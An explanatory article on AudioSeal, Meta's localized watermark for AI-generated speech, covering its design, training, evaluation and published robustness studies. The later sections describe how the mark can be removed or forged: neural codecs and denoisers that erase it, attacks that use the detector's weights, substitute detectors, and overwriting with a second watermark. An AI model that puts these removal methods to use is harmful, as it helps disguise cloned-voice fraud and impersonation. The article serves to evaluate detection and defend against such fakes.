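# AudioSeal: Meta's localized watermark for AI-generated speech

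## What AudioSeal is and where it came from

AudioSeal is a method for marking AI-generated speech so that software can recognise it later. It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector. The generator takes finished audio and computes a watermark to add to it, a faint signal that people do not notice. The detector takes any audio and outputs the probability that the watermark is present at each sample. A sample is one measured value of a sound wave, and AudioSeal works at 16,000 samples a second. The detector can therefore pick out a short synthetic passage in an otherwise genuine recording, if whoever synthesized the passage also watermarked it.

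Six researchers developed AudioSeal, most of them at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR or the French research institute Inria. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez et al., 2024) presents it as the first audio watermark designed for localization, which means detecting which samples of a recording carry the mark, not only whether the recording does. The paper was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the code and trained networks are free to download.

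### Two ways to identify a cloned voice

Several models can clone a person's voice from a three-second recording and synthesize new speech in it. Others edit existing speech. Voicebox, which Meta introduced in 2023, regenerates a missing stretch of a recording from a transcript and the surrounding audio, so a forger could change a few words and leave the rest genuine. People worry that such models will be used for fraud, impersonation and political deception, such as the fake recording that urged US voters to abstain in early 2024.

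The older way to catch such audio is passive detection, in which researchers train a classifier on real and synthetic speech to find the differences between them. Its appeal is that it needs no help from the person who made the fake. But the differences shrink as speech models improve, and classifiers tend to do badly on audio that is compressed, slowed down or covered with noise. In *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) even claim that neither expert listeners nor purpose-built detectors can still reliably tell AI speech from human speech.

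Watermarking instead relies on the company or person generating the speech to add a hidden signal. The detector searches for that signal, regardless of how natural the voice sounds.

A watermark detector's true positive rate is the share of watermarked audio that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked audio that it wrongly flags. The false positive rate matters especially on a large platform, where most audio carries no watermark. San Roman and colleagues imagine a service that checks a billion clips a day with a false positive rate of one in a thousand and a true positive rate of 50%. That service would send about a million clips to human reviewers every day and still miss half of the watermarked ones.

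### The comparison on Voicebox speech

San Roman and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 clips of about five seconds each from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. They masked 30%, 50% or 90% of the phonemes in each clip and had Voicebox fill the gaps. They then watermarked the Voicebox clips so that they could compare AudioSeal's detector with a classifier for Voicebox output.

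Both methods distinguished the Voicebox clips from the original recordings every time. The researchers then replaced the originals with re-synthesized versions. They converted each recording to a Mel spectrogram, a map of its energy over frequency and time, and used a vocoder, a neural network, to turn that back into a waveform. The words and the voice were still a real person's. The classifier's accuracy fell to 90.7% with 90% of the input masked, 80.9% with 50% masked and 70.4% with 30% masked, while AudioSeal's stayed at 100% in all three cases.

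The classifier had probably learned to detect vocoder artifacts. Only the Voicebox speech has been through a vocoder, so these artifacts alone are enough to separate it from original recordings. Once the real speech has similar artifacts, the classifier has much less information to tell the two apart. It also did worst where Voicebox had the least to fill in and the most real speech to copy from, which is discouraging for detecting small edits.

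The errors ran in both directions. At 70.4% accuracy the classifier caught 68% of the Voicebox clips. Its false positive rate was about 27%, going by the precision and recall in *Seamless* (2023), an earlier Meta paper with the same classifier results. (San Roman and colleagues print 19.4%, which does not fit their own accuracy figure if the two classes are of equal size.)

The comparison favored AudioSeal, though. The classifier had to judge whether speech was synthetic, while AudioSeal's detector only had to find a signal that the experimenters had just added, in audio that nobody had edited since. The detector would have reported a Voicebox clip without the watermark as unmarked. The 100% result shows that when the maker of the speech cooperates by watermarking it, detection doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is or on what had been done to the genuine recordings beforehand.

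### What a watermark can carry

A zero-bit watermark conveys only whether it is present. A multi-bit watermark hides a string of binary digits, such as a number that identifies a user or a model. San Roman and colleagues argue, from earlier theory, that a watermark becomes more robust as its message gets shorter. AudioSeal separates detection, which is zero-bit, from attribution, which uses an optional 16-bit message with 65,536 possible values to identify the model or version that produced the audio.

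AudioSeal is also a post-hoc watermark, meaning it is added to finished audio rather than built into the process that generates the speech. It therefore works with any speech model without retraining, but anyone running the model can skip the watermarking step.

### WavMark and its limits

When the AudioSeal team began, the leading system was WavMark (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft Research Asia and Renmin University of China. Its developers were also concerned about cloned voices, but their design follows the older practice of hiding messages in audio for copyright protection, where the task is to read a message from a file already believed to contain one.

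WavMark hides 32 bits in each one-second segment of audio. A single network does both the hiding and the reading, run forwards for one and backwards for the other. It repeats the same 32 bits segment after segment, so that a clip with its beginning cut off still contains complete copies. The difficulty is finding where a copy starts. Earlier systems placed a special marker, a synchronization code, in front of each copy, and changing the playback speed could break it. Chen and colleagues turned the first 10 of the 32 bits into a fixed pattern, which left 22 for the message, and searched by brute force:

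1. Decode a one-second window of the audio.
2. Compare the first ten bits with the pattern.
3. Slide the window along by 0.05 seconds and try again.

WavMark was trained with the window shifted at random by up to a tenth of a second, so its decoder tolerates small misalignments and steps of 0.05 seconds are small enough. On clips of 10 to 20 seconds, across ten common edits such as MP3 compression and added echo, WavMark got 0.48% of the bits wrong on average, compared with 14.08% for Audiowmark, a leading open-source tool.

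San Roman and colleagues find three faults in this design when the task is to detect AI speech. The most serious, because it undermines the error rates themselves, is that the decoder's training included no unmarked audio. A decoder of this kind always outputs 32 bits, whether or not the audio contains a message. To decide whether a clip is watermarked, one counts the matches $M$ between the decoded bits and the expected ones, and flags the clip if $M$ reaches some threshold $\tau$. Suppose that unmarked audio yields random bits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then the false positive rate follows from coin-tossing alone, with $k$ the number of bits:

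$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = P(M \ge \tau) = \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{i=\tau}^{k}\binom{k}{i}$$

For 32 bits and a threshold of 24 matches, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.35%. One argument for multi-bit marks was that this rate could be calculated in advance. But when San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's decoder on 10,000 genuine clips, its raw outputs centred on 0.38 rather than 0.5, so the decoded bits were heavily skewed towards 0. A message of mostly zeros will therefore match unmarked audio far more often than the formula implies. For an all-zero message, the real rate was much higher than the theoretical one.

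WavMark's one-second resolution is another problem, because it cannot mark a shorter stretch of audio or place a mark more precisely. Many words last less than a second, and changing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The search is also slow on unmarked audio. When a window matches the pattern, the search can jump ahead a full second. Unmarked audio normally has no match, so the decoder has to try every step, twenty for each second of sound. On clips of one to ten seconds, San Roman and colleagues measured an average of 106 milliseconds for watermarked audio and 1,711 milliseconds for unmarked audio on the same graphics processor. Most uploads to a social network carry no watermark, so the slow case is the normal one. Chen and colleagues knew that the search was slow. On an ordinary processor it ran at 0.38 times real time, so a minute of audio took more than two and a half minutes.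 They considered this tolerable because detection is usually less urgent than encoding. That seems reasonable for a copyright dispute, but not for screening uploads. AudioSeal needs no search because its detector labels all the samples in a single pass.

### From Seamless to version 0.2

AudioSeal's direct forerunner was SeamlessWM, a watermark included in *Seamless*, Meta's late-2023 paper on speech translation. Hady Elsahar, Pierre Fernandez and Robin San Roman developed SeamlessWM and later co-authored the AudioSeal paper. SeamlessWM already paired a generator with a detector and gave a decision for every sample, but it carried no message, and its training used a cruder measure of what people can hear. The Voicebox comparison also dates from this stage, with SeamlessWM in place of AudioSeal and the same perfect scores. AudioSeal's claim to be the first localized watermark for AI speech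 therefore holds only if one treats SeamlessWM as an early version of it, which is reasonable. Meta put SeamlessWM to use at once, and according to its *Seamless Communication* page, all audio from its expressive translation models carries a watermark.

In its announcement of Audiobox, the successor to Voicebox, Meta wrote that both the model and its public demo watermarked their output automatically, with detection "down to the frame level", but did not name the method (*Audiobox*, 30 November 2023). The technical report, *Audiobox* (11 December 2023), includes a test of "Seamless Watermark" on Audiobox output, which suggests that Audiobox used this earlier form of the watermark rather than AudioSeal itself. The report's test does not mention the demo, so it is an inference that the demo used the same watermark, though a fairly safe one because Meta had not yet released anything under the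 name AudioSeal. The demo was offline by February 2026.

The name became public in January 2024, when the team posted its paper. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, says the code repository was created on 26 January. The later dates come from the release list on the project page, Facebook Research's *AudioSeal*. On 2 April the team extended the permissive MIT licence to the trained weights as well as the code, and told users they could now put AudioSeal into commercial products. ICML accepted the paper at the end of May. The training code, released on 17 June, is important for companies that want a private detector. The authors advise keeping a detector's weights secret, but the ready-made detector's weights are public, so these companies have to train their own.

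Meta announced the release more widely that June. In press coverage that Slashdot excerpted, Elsahar said detection was between 90% and 100% accurate, a more cautious estimate than the perfect scores on clean Voicebox clips. At that point, Meta had no plans to apply the watermark to audio from its own tools.

AudioSeal's project page gives 12 December 2024 as the release date of version 0.2, but its changelog gives 9 December 2025. The later date is almost certainly correct, because the code change that introduced 0.2.0 replaced version 0.1.8, which the changelog lists under April 2025. That same code change added the 2024 date to the project page, so the year there is most likely a typo. The later date also fits Ecosyste.ms's record of the repository, which on 17 December 2024 showed no new code since 26 October.

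The main addition in version 0.2 is streaming. Earlier versions needed a complete piece of audio, while the new streaming models can watermark speech chunk by chunk as it arrives, keeping some of the network's intermediate results from one chunk to the next. That suits live uses such as voice assistants or simultaneous translation, where speech has to be sent out before the whole utterance is ready.

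## How AudioSeal embeds, locates and reads its mark

Take a ten-second clip of cloned speech. At 16,000 samples a second it is a list of 160,000 numbers, $s$. AudioSeal's generator reads the list and outputs a second list of the same length, $\delta$, which is the watermark. The watermarked clip is the sum of the two:

$$s_w = s + \delta$$

The generator computes the watermark $\delta$ from the speech, so it differs from clip to clip and its volume rises and falls with that of the speech.

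The generator and detector both borrow their design from EnCodec, Meta's neural codec, which compresses audio and then reconstructs it. The generator's first half shortens the speech in four stages, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so that 320 samples become one frame and a second of speech becomes 50 frames. Its second half expands the frames into a watermark as long as the original speech. The detector shortens the audio in the same way, with its own weights, then expands the frames and gives every sample a probability between 0 and 1. Because these probabilities are computed from frames 20 milliseconds apart, one shouldn't expect AudioSeal to locate the edge of a watermark to the exact sample. Larger networks would probably not help much, since San Roman and colleagues tried a much larger and slower design and got about the same sound quality and localization.

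### Training the two networks

The team trained the generator and detector together on 4,500 hours of VoxPopuli, a collection of recordings from the European Parliament. They needed no synthetic speech, since the detector only has to learn what the watermark looks like. Training runs on one-second pieces, and each step goes roughly as follows:

1. The generator computes a watermark for the piece and adds it.
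2. The training program picks five random starting points and treats the next tenth of a second after each. It restores the original speech with a probability of 40%, inserts silence with 20%, inserts other audio with 20%, and otherwise leaves the stretch alone.
3. The program applies one edit to the result, such as a filter, an echo or added noise.
4. The detector labels every sample, and the program adjusts both networks to reduce the errors.

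Localization comes from the second step. After it, a piece may switch between watermarked and unwatermarked audio several times within a second, so a single label for the whole piece would be wrong much of the time. The third step is meant to make detection robust to edits, and the program chooses an edit more often when the detector does worse on it.

The detector's errors go into a localization loss, which is the average cross-entropy over all $T$ samples:

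$$\mathcal{L}_{loc} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[y_t \log D(s')_t + (1-y_t)\log\big(1-D(s')_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the audio that the detector receives, $D(s')_t$ is its output for sample $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if that sample carries the watermark and 0 if it doesn't. For a watermarked sample, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The detector also trains on plenty of unwatermarked audio, which WavMark's decoder never did.

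With this loss alone, the generator could succeed by adding a loud buzz, so several other losses penalize audible changes. Three come from EnCodec's training: one limits the size of $\delta$, one compares the Mel spectrograms of the original and watermarked audio, and one uses additional networks trained to tell the two apart.

The fourth is new, and relies on auditory masking: people fail to hear a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range. The program cuts both the speech and the watermark into frequency bands $b$ and short time windows $w$. In each cell it subtracts the speech's loudness from the watermark's, then takes a weighted sum:

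$$l_b^w = \mathrm{Loudness}(\delta_b^w) - \mathrm{Loudness}(s_b^w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{loud} = \sum_{b,w}\mathrm{softmax}(l)_b^w \; l_b^w$$

The softmax makes each cell's weight proportional to $e^{l}$, so the cells where the watermark stands out most dominate the loss. Suppose the watermark is 15, 18 and 40 decibels quieter than the speech in three cells. Their weights are about 95%, 5% and practically zero, and the loss is −15.1. The softmax removes the incentive that a plain average would give the generator to lower its loss by making the watermark even quieter in the third cell, where nobody can hear it anyway.

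This is a simplified picture of hearing. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who present a rival watermark from Dolby and Lehigh University in *XAttnMark*, object that AudioSeal's loss treats each cell in isolation. A loud sound also hides quieter sounds at neighbouring frequencies and for a short time afterwards, up to 200 milliseconds in their model, so AudioSeal presumably misses some places where it could hide its mark.

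As expected, the loss seems to put the watermark mostly at low frequencies, where speech has most of its energy. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of watermarks for images, audio and video, shows the energy of AudioSeal's watermark concentrated below about 2,000 hertz.

### What listeners hear

AudioSeal changes the audio more than WavMark does by the usual engineering measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the watermark. The ratio is 26 decibels for AudioSeal and 38 for WavMark, so AudioSeal's watermark has about 17 times as much power.

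Listeners preferred AudioSeal's watermark to WavMark's, even though AudioSeal's is stronger. The reason is apparently that AudioSeal puts its watermark where it bothers people less. San Roman and colleagues had at least 20 people rate each of 100 ten-second speech clips from 0 to 100, with the original for reference. AudioSeal averaged 77.1, WavMark 71.5 and unwatermarked audio 80.5. AudioSeal also scored higher on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, with 4.47 to WavMark's 4.30.

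The margins of error on the two listener scores, about 6 and 7 points, overlap, so this test alone is only moderate evidence that AudioSeal sounds better. But Liu and colleagues found the same order in a smaller test, with eight clips of speech and music and 12 valid participants. AudioSeal scored about 91, WavMark 88 and untouched audio 95. Audiowmark, the older open-source tool, scored highest among the watermarks, at about 94. Liu and colleagues' own system, which has a more elaborate model of masking, only matched AudioSeal.

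Audio quality is slightly lower outside English. On synthetic German and French speech, AudioSeal's PESQ scores are 4.24 and 4.20, against 4.45 on English speech from Voicebox. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on AudioSeal, suggests that the loudness loss hides the watermark in the frequency bands of English speech, which may suit other languages less well. WavMark's results in the same table make me doubt that this is the main reason.

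 WavMark has no loudness loss, and its scores drop by almost the same amounts.

### Finding one cloned second

To detect whether a clip is watermarked, one averages the detector's probabilities over the whole clip and flags it if the average exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. To locate the watermark within the clip, one applies the threshold to each sample separately.

The two can disagree. Suppose a forger replaces one second of a genuine ten-second recording with cloned speech that carries the watermark. That second is 16,000 of the 160,000 samples. An ideal detector outputs 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest, so localization marks exactly the right second. The average, however, is

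$$\frac{16{,}000 \times 1 + 144{,}000 \times 0}{160{,}000} = 0.1$$

which is far below 0.5, and whole-clip detection passes the recording as unwatermarked. The same happens with any splice that fills less than half of the clip. Facebook Research describes the whole-clip result in its software as the probability that the audio is watermarked, which is misleading here: the score is 0.1 although the detector has no doubt about the cloned second.

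A lower threshold would catch this splice, but the average shrinks as the recording gets longer. In a ten-minute recording, one cloned second gives an average of 0.0017. A platform looking for splices would do better to flag any run of watermarked samples longer than a set length. It would have to run its own tests to find that rule's false positive rate, because the published rates are for whole clips.

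To test localization, San Roman and colleagues watermarked a randomly placed segment of each ten-second clip and compared the samples the detector flagged with those that carried the watermark. They measured the overlap by intersection over union, which is the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. When the watermark covered one second of the ten, they report a score of 0.99 for AudioSeal and 0.35 for WavMark.

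An appendix table in the same paper gives AudioSeal 0.802, rather than 0.99, for what it describes as the same test. If the detector finds the whole second and errs only by marking too much, 0.99 means about 10 milliseconds of excess and 0.802 means about 250, enough to include a neighbouring word. The 0.99 was already in the first version of the paper, from January 2024, and the table was added in a later version. Fernandez repeats both figures without explaining the gap. A different model is unlikely to explain it, since the quality scores beside the 0.802 are identical to those of the main model. The 0.99 may instead be the share of correctly labelled samples, which the team also measured, although a score of 0.802 would imply a share of about 98%, which is close to 0.99 but not equal.

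Until someone settles this, 0.802 is the safer figure, and it is still more than twice WavMark's. The shortest segment in the test was one second, so neither figure measures how well AudioSeal locates a single short word.

Speed is a clearer advantage. The detector takes about 3 milliseconds per clip on a graphics processor, whether or not the clip is watermarked. San Roman and colleagues report that this is 485 times faster than WavMark on unwatermarked audio. (Their average times give a ratio of 526, so they may have calculated a ratio for each clip and averaged those.) Checking a billion short clips a day would take about 38 such processors with AudioSeal and nearly 20,000 with WavMark. Adding the watermark takes 7 milliseconds, 14 times faster than WavMark, though *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* reports that it is only six to seven times faster.

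### Reading the message

AudioSeal adds the optional 16-bit message in the middle of the generator, where the speech is in its shortened form. For each bit position, it has learned one vector for 0 and one for 1. It sums the 16 vectors that match the message's bits and adds the total to every frame, so in principle any stretch of the watermarked clip contains the whole message.

The detector has 16 extra outputs per sample, one for each bit. To attribute a clip, one averages each output over the samples that the detector has marked as watermarked, rounds each average to 0 or 1, and finds the known identifier that differs from the result in the fewest bits. The detector outputs 16 bits even when it finds no watermark, but they are then random, so one has to check the detection result first.

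San Roman and colleagues' results don't support their claim that, even after edits, AudioSeal "almost perfectly attributes an audio to one model among 1,000". The team watermarked 1,000 five-second clips with 100 different messages each, applied a range of edits, and set the detection threshold for a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The table shows the results as shares of all watermarked clips.

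| Possible models | AudioSeal, correct | AudioSeal, wrong model | WavMark, correct | WavMark, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 0% | 58.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 2.5% | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 61.4% | 6.8% | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 59.3% | 9.0% | 56.6% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 4.0% |

(The paper defines the wrong attributions as a share of detected clips. But in every row the correct and wrong figures add up to about the same total, 68% for AudioSeal and 58% for WavMark, so they must be shares of all clips.)

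With only one possible model, attribution cannot go wrong, so the first row is the detection rate. Most of AudioSeal's failures are clips in which the detector missed the watermark. Among the clips it did detect, it attributed 87% to the right model with 1,000 candidates and 83% with 10,000. Liu and colleagues got similar figures on speech from the same collection, 81% and 84%. AudioSeal did worse on music, correctly attributing only 69% of the detected clips even without any edits. This is partly because AudioSeal was trained only on speech, while Liu and colleagues' own system was trained on both speech and music.

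AudioSeal is slightly ahead of WavMark in overall accuracy, which San Roman and colleagues argue "is what ultimately matters". But how much overall accuracy matters depends on the use. If a platform wants to hold a company responsible for a fake, naming the wrong company is worse than naming none, and with 10,000 candidates AudioSeal names the wrong one about three times as often as WavMark.

One reason for the errors is that, with only 16 bits, a single wrong bit can make one identifier look like another. If 10,000 random identifiers out of the 65,536 possible are in use and the detector gets one bit wrong, an average of 2.4 other identifiers match the result at least as well as the right one. With 100 in use, the average is 0.02. Training also gave the message a low priority, weighting its loss at 1 and the localization loss at 10.

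Liu and colleagues blame the architecture. The generator adds the same vector to every frame, so the message cannot vary over time, and the detector doesn't share the generator's table of vectors, so it has to learn the code from scratch. When they trained AudioSeal's design themselves, it reached 99% detection accuracy within 30,000 steps but still got only about 70% of message bits right after 50,000. The original training took 600,000 steps, so this result is better evidence that the message is slow to learn than that it cannot be learned.

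The message can survive milder conditions very well. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, AudioSeal got at least 99.7% of the bits right across six compression formats. If the errors are independent, all 16 bits would be correct in at least about 95% of clips.

### False positives

Ideally, a detector's score would come with a p-value, the probability that unwatermarked audio would score at least as high by chance. Some text watermarks allow this because a secret key determines which scores to expect by chance. AudioSeal's detector is a trained network, and no theory predicts its outputs on unwatermarked audio. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 10% chance of error. The only way to find the false positive rate is to run the detector on a lot of unwatermarked audio and count how often it reports a watermark.

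Counting errors in a test is a poor way to measure very low error rates. San Roman and colleagues tested 10,000 unwatermarked, unedited VoxPopuli clips and report a false positive rate of 0.00. Even with no errors, a test of that size can only rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false flags a day on a platform that checks a billion clips daily. On AudioSet, a collection of everyday sounds, the measured false positive rate was 1.1 in 1,000.

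If a platform checks about a billion clips a day, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 produces about a million false flags a day. The share of flags that are false depends on how many clips carry the watermark. If 100,000 do and the detector finds every one, about 91% of the flagged clips are still false alarms. To get down to 1,000 false flags a day, the platform would need a rate of one in a million, and confirming that rate would require testing the detector on about three million unwatermarked clips without a single error.

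Fernandez, who co-developed AudioSeal, says its two key limitations are the lack of a mathematically grounded p-value and its weakness against deliberate attacks. The thesis concludes that AudioSeal should serve as "a filtering tool to flag suspicious content", not as definitive proof that audio is fake or authentic. A platform that follows this advice would use the detector to decide which clips to examine further, and would want other evidence before removing a clip or accusing anyone.

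## How the mark holds up under editing, compression and attack

People usually compress a clip before it reaches a platform, and they may also speed it up or put music under it. San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal against 14 such edits, using 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unwatermarked ten-second clips from VoxPopuli. They applied the same edits to both sets, mostly at harsher settings than in training.

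The summary measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detection threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random watermarked clip scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AudioSeal averaged 0.97 and WavMark 0.84. The table shows each detector's accuracy for some of the edits.

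| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec compression | 98% | 51% |
| Playback 25% faster | 99% | 50% |
| White noise | 91% | 50% |
| Low-pass filter (keeps sound below 500 Hz) | 99% | 50% |
| High-pass filter (keeps sound above 1,500 Hz) | 61% | 100% |

The high-pass filter causes most of AudioSeal's drop in detection performance, and without it the average AUC would be above 0.99. The loudness loss puts the watermark mostly at low frequencies, which this filter removes. San Roman and colleagues argue that the weakness matters little because the filter also ruins the speech. Its PESQ score falls to 1.85, compared with 2.93 after a low-pass filter with the same 1,500 Hz cutoff. Their argument is reasonable if the attacker wants the fake to sound convincing.

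More seriously, these accuracies are best cases. For each edit, the team picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the edited clips. A platform can't do this, because it doesn't know how an upload was edited. In the table's test, the true positive rate averaged 98% and the false positive rate 4%. The 68% detection rate in the attribution test, where the team fixed the false positive rate at one in a thousand, is more realistic, though those clips were shorter.

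### Repeated compression and background music

Platforms often compress the same clip more than once. *Productionizing Audio Watermarking for Short-Form Video* (Lumpert, 2025) reports tests by a Meta team that wanted to use watermarks in short videos. When the team made the watermark at 16,000 samples a second, detection accuracy was 100% after one round of encoding and 90.5% after two. At 48,000 samples a second, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 53.5%, close to guessing. According to the team, encoding can damage the high-frequency parts of a watermark, and a lower sample rate keeps the watermark out of that range.

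The 90.5% accuracy was probably measured with the watermark at half its normal amplitude. When the team compared different strengths, half amplitude gave the same accuracy and an identical AUC. The team chose it as the best compromise between audibility and detection. Accuracy was 99.5% at full strength and 73.5% at quarter strength.

Music 10 decibels quieter than the speech lowered accuracy further, from 89% to 79% when the team mixed it in before watermarking and to 73.5% when they mixed it in afterwards.

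These results may not be about AudioSeal, because the team doesn't name the model it tested. It cites the papers on AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, a watermark designed against voice cloning. AudioSeal seems the most likely of these because the team is at Meta and 16,000 samples a second is AudioSeal's native rate. If the team did test AudioSeal, the failure at 48,000 is mainly a warning against running the model at a rate it wasn't trained for.

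### When a network rebuilds the speech

MP3 and similar formats discard some detail but keep the waveform roughly intact. Many newer speech codecs alter it much more, and AudioSeal's watermark rarely survives them. In *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested five neural watermarks on 200 five-second clips of studio speech, with a false positive rate of 1%. They detected AudioSeal's watermark in every clip after MP3, Opus (a widely used compression format) and the neural codec EnCodec. They detected it in 0 to 1% of clips after five other neural codecs, all designed for speech, and in 2 to 4% after a neural denoiser.

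The rebuilt speech still sounded good, at least by automatic measures. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave the five codecs between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5, slightly above MP3's 4.5. A speech recognizer's transcripts of the rebuilt speech changed by no more than 1% of characters, compared with up to 10% after denoising. O'Reilly and colleagues did not run a listening test, so the ratings are only estimates.

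The watermark disappears because these codecs don't preserve the exact waveform. The encoder reduces each second of speech to a few thousand bits, which can describe the words, the voice and the timing, and the decoder fills in plausible fine detail based on what it learned from other recordings. AudioSeal's watermark has about one four-hundredth of the speech's power and sits where listeners won't notice it, so the encoder discards it and the decoder can't restore it. Similarly, a denoiser trained to output clean speech will tend to remove the watermark along with the noise.

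How much an edit damages the watermark has little to do with how bad it makes the audio sound. O'Reilly and colleagues still detected AudioSeal's watermark in 85% of clips after adding noise as loud as the speech itself. AudioSeal was not unusually weak against denoising, after which none of the five watermarks was detectable in more than 4% of clips.

In the earlier comparison on Voicebox speech, the researchers re-synthesized only the genuine recordings, so they did not test this weakness. When O'Reilly and colleagues put watermarked speech through five vocoders, AudioSeal's detection rate fell to between 0 and 47%.

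A platform that adopted such a codec to save bandwidth would erase most AudioSeal watermarks from the speech it carries, even if nobody was trying to remove them. O'Reilly and colleagues still see some use for these watermarks, partly as a deterrent to misuse, which fits Fernandez's view of AudioSeal as a filter.

### Why the studies disagree

*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Duke University and Google, reports much worse results for EnCodec and Opus compression. Both made the detector miss a large share of watermarked clips while an automatic quality score stayed at 3 out of 5 or higher.

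Thresholds probably explain much of the difference. *AudioMarkBench* set AudioSeal's threshold on unedited clips, at 0.15 for one dataset and 0.1 for the other, and kept it for every edit. O'Reilly and colleagues set a new threshold for each edit, as AudioSeal's developers had done. If a codec lowered the scores of watermarked clips from almost 1 to 0.08, while unwatermarked clips scored 0.01, a fixed threshold of 0.15 would miss every watermark and a new threshold of 0.05 would catch them all. The fixed threshold is closer to what a platform would experience, and 0.15 is already more lenient than AudioSeal's default of 0.5.

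Bitrates matter too, at least for EnCodec, which *AudioMarkBench* tested at bitrates down to a sixteenth of the one O'Reilly and colleagues used. For Opus, *AudioMarkBench* used bitrates from slightly below theirs to more than ten times as high, so the threshold is the more likely explanation.

The results on speed are harder to reconcile. San Roman and colleagues played clips 25% faster and detected 99% of the watermarks, and *AudioMarkBench* also found that speed changes did little harm. But O'Reilly and colleagues changed the speed by at most 5% and detected only 15%. Thresholds can't be the reason, since San Roman's and O'Reilly's teams both chose a new one for each edit, and San Roman's team had almost no false positives. The teams may have changed the speed in different ways or used different versions of AudioSeal, but none of the three papers settles the question, so it isn't safe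 to assume that the watermark survives a small change of speed.

In *SoK*, a survey of audio watermarks, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of alteration and found that none survived all of them. They measured the share of message bits that the detector read correctly, which would be about 50% by guessing, so their results bear more on attribution than on detection. AudioSeal did well under noise, MP3 compression and filters, often getting more than 80% of the bits right. It failed under pitch shifting, time stretching, cutting and voice conversion, in which a network renders the same words in another voice. The failure under cutting is surprising, since any remaining stretch should still contain the whole message.

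AudioSeal's message also failed to survive re-recording. When Wen and colleagues played clips through a laptop speaker and recorded them from half a metre away, the bits they recovered were close to random. WavMark and Timbre did much better at that distance. The test used only five clips per watermark, but it resembles ordinary situations, such as someone filming a voice message as it plays aloud. Room echo alone may not explain the failure, since O'Reilly and colleagues simulated it and still detected AudioSeal's watermark in 96% of clips.

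### Differences between voices

*AudioMarkBench* also tested whether the watermark works equally well for different groups of speakers. It used 20,000 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, balanced across 25 languages, two sexes and four age groups. With added noise, AudioSeal's detector missed the watermark more often in women's voices than in men's. After EnCodec compression, it also wrongly flagged unwatermarked clips of women more often.

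The difference under noise is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of about 2 in a million. But with 10,000 clips per sex, even a small difference could produce a p-value that low. The false flags are more worrying, because a platform that relied on the detector would question genuine recordings of women more often than those of men.

Robustness also varied by language. Georgian speech kept its watermark relatively well under noise. Esperanto did well with AudioSeal but badly with WavMark, which suggests that the differences depend on the watermark as well as the language. The team found no consistent differences between age groups.

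### What an attacker needs to know

How well AudioSeal resists a deliberate attack depends partly on what the attacker knows. San Roman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 watermarked five-second clips.

An attacker who has the detector's weights can work out which tiny changes to the audio will lower its score. Such changes raised the detection error by around 80% while PESQ stayed above 4, so the speech still sounded good. An attacker who knows only the training recipe can train a substitute detector and find changes that lower its score, hoping they also work on the real one. An attacker who has only a supply of watermarked clips can train a classifier to recognize them and use that as the substitute. Attackers without the real weights had to degrade the audio badly to raise the error by 50%.

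This is why San Roman and colleagues advise keeping the detector's weights secret, but not the training code or the fact that a company watermarks its audio.

*AudioMarkBench* supports this advice, especially for forgery. Attackers with the weights could remove and forge every watermark tested while keeping reasonable audio quality. Without the weights, forgery mostly failed unless they badly damaged the audio, even when they could query the detector thousands of times. Removal by repeated queries worked well against WavMark and Timbre, but it degraded the audio much more when used against AudioSeal.

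Keeping AudioSeal's weights secret mainly helps stop people from making genuine recordings test as watermarked. It does less to prevent removal, because attackers can erase the watermark with the codecs and denoisers in O'Reilly and colleagues' tests without knowing anything about AudioSeal.

Anyone can download AudioSeal's ready-made detector and generator, and the generator can add the same watermark to real recordings as well as synthetic ones. A positive result from the public detector is therefore weak evidence that a recording is fake if someone has a motive to discredit it.

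A company that trains its own private pair of networks is better protected against forgery, but outsiders can then check a clip only with the company's help. Private training does much less to protect the hidden message. In *Yours or Mine?*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Yao, Huang and colleagues studied overwriting, where an attacker adds a second watermark to replace the first one's message. They used models with AudioSeal's design that they had trained independently, with different data or a different training method. The original message became unreadable in every clip, with about half of its bits wrong.

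Yao and colleagues infer that separately trained models learn to embed their watermarks in similar ways, so keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect its watermark. But they measured only the message, not whether the original detector still reported a watermark. It may well have, given how similar the two watermarks are. A platform would then still know that the clip was watermarked, but not which model it came from.

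### More robust successors

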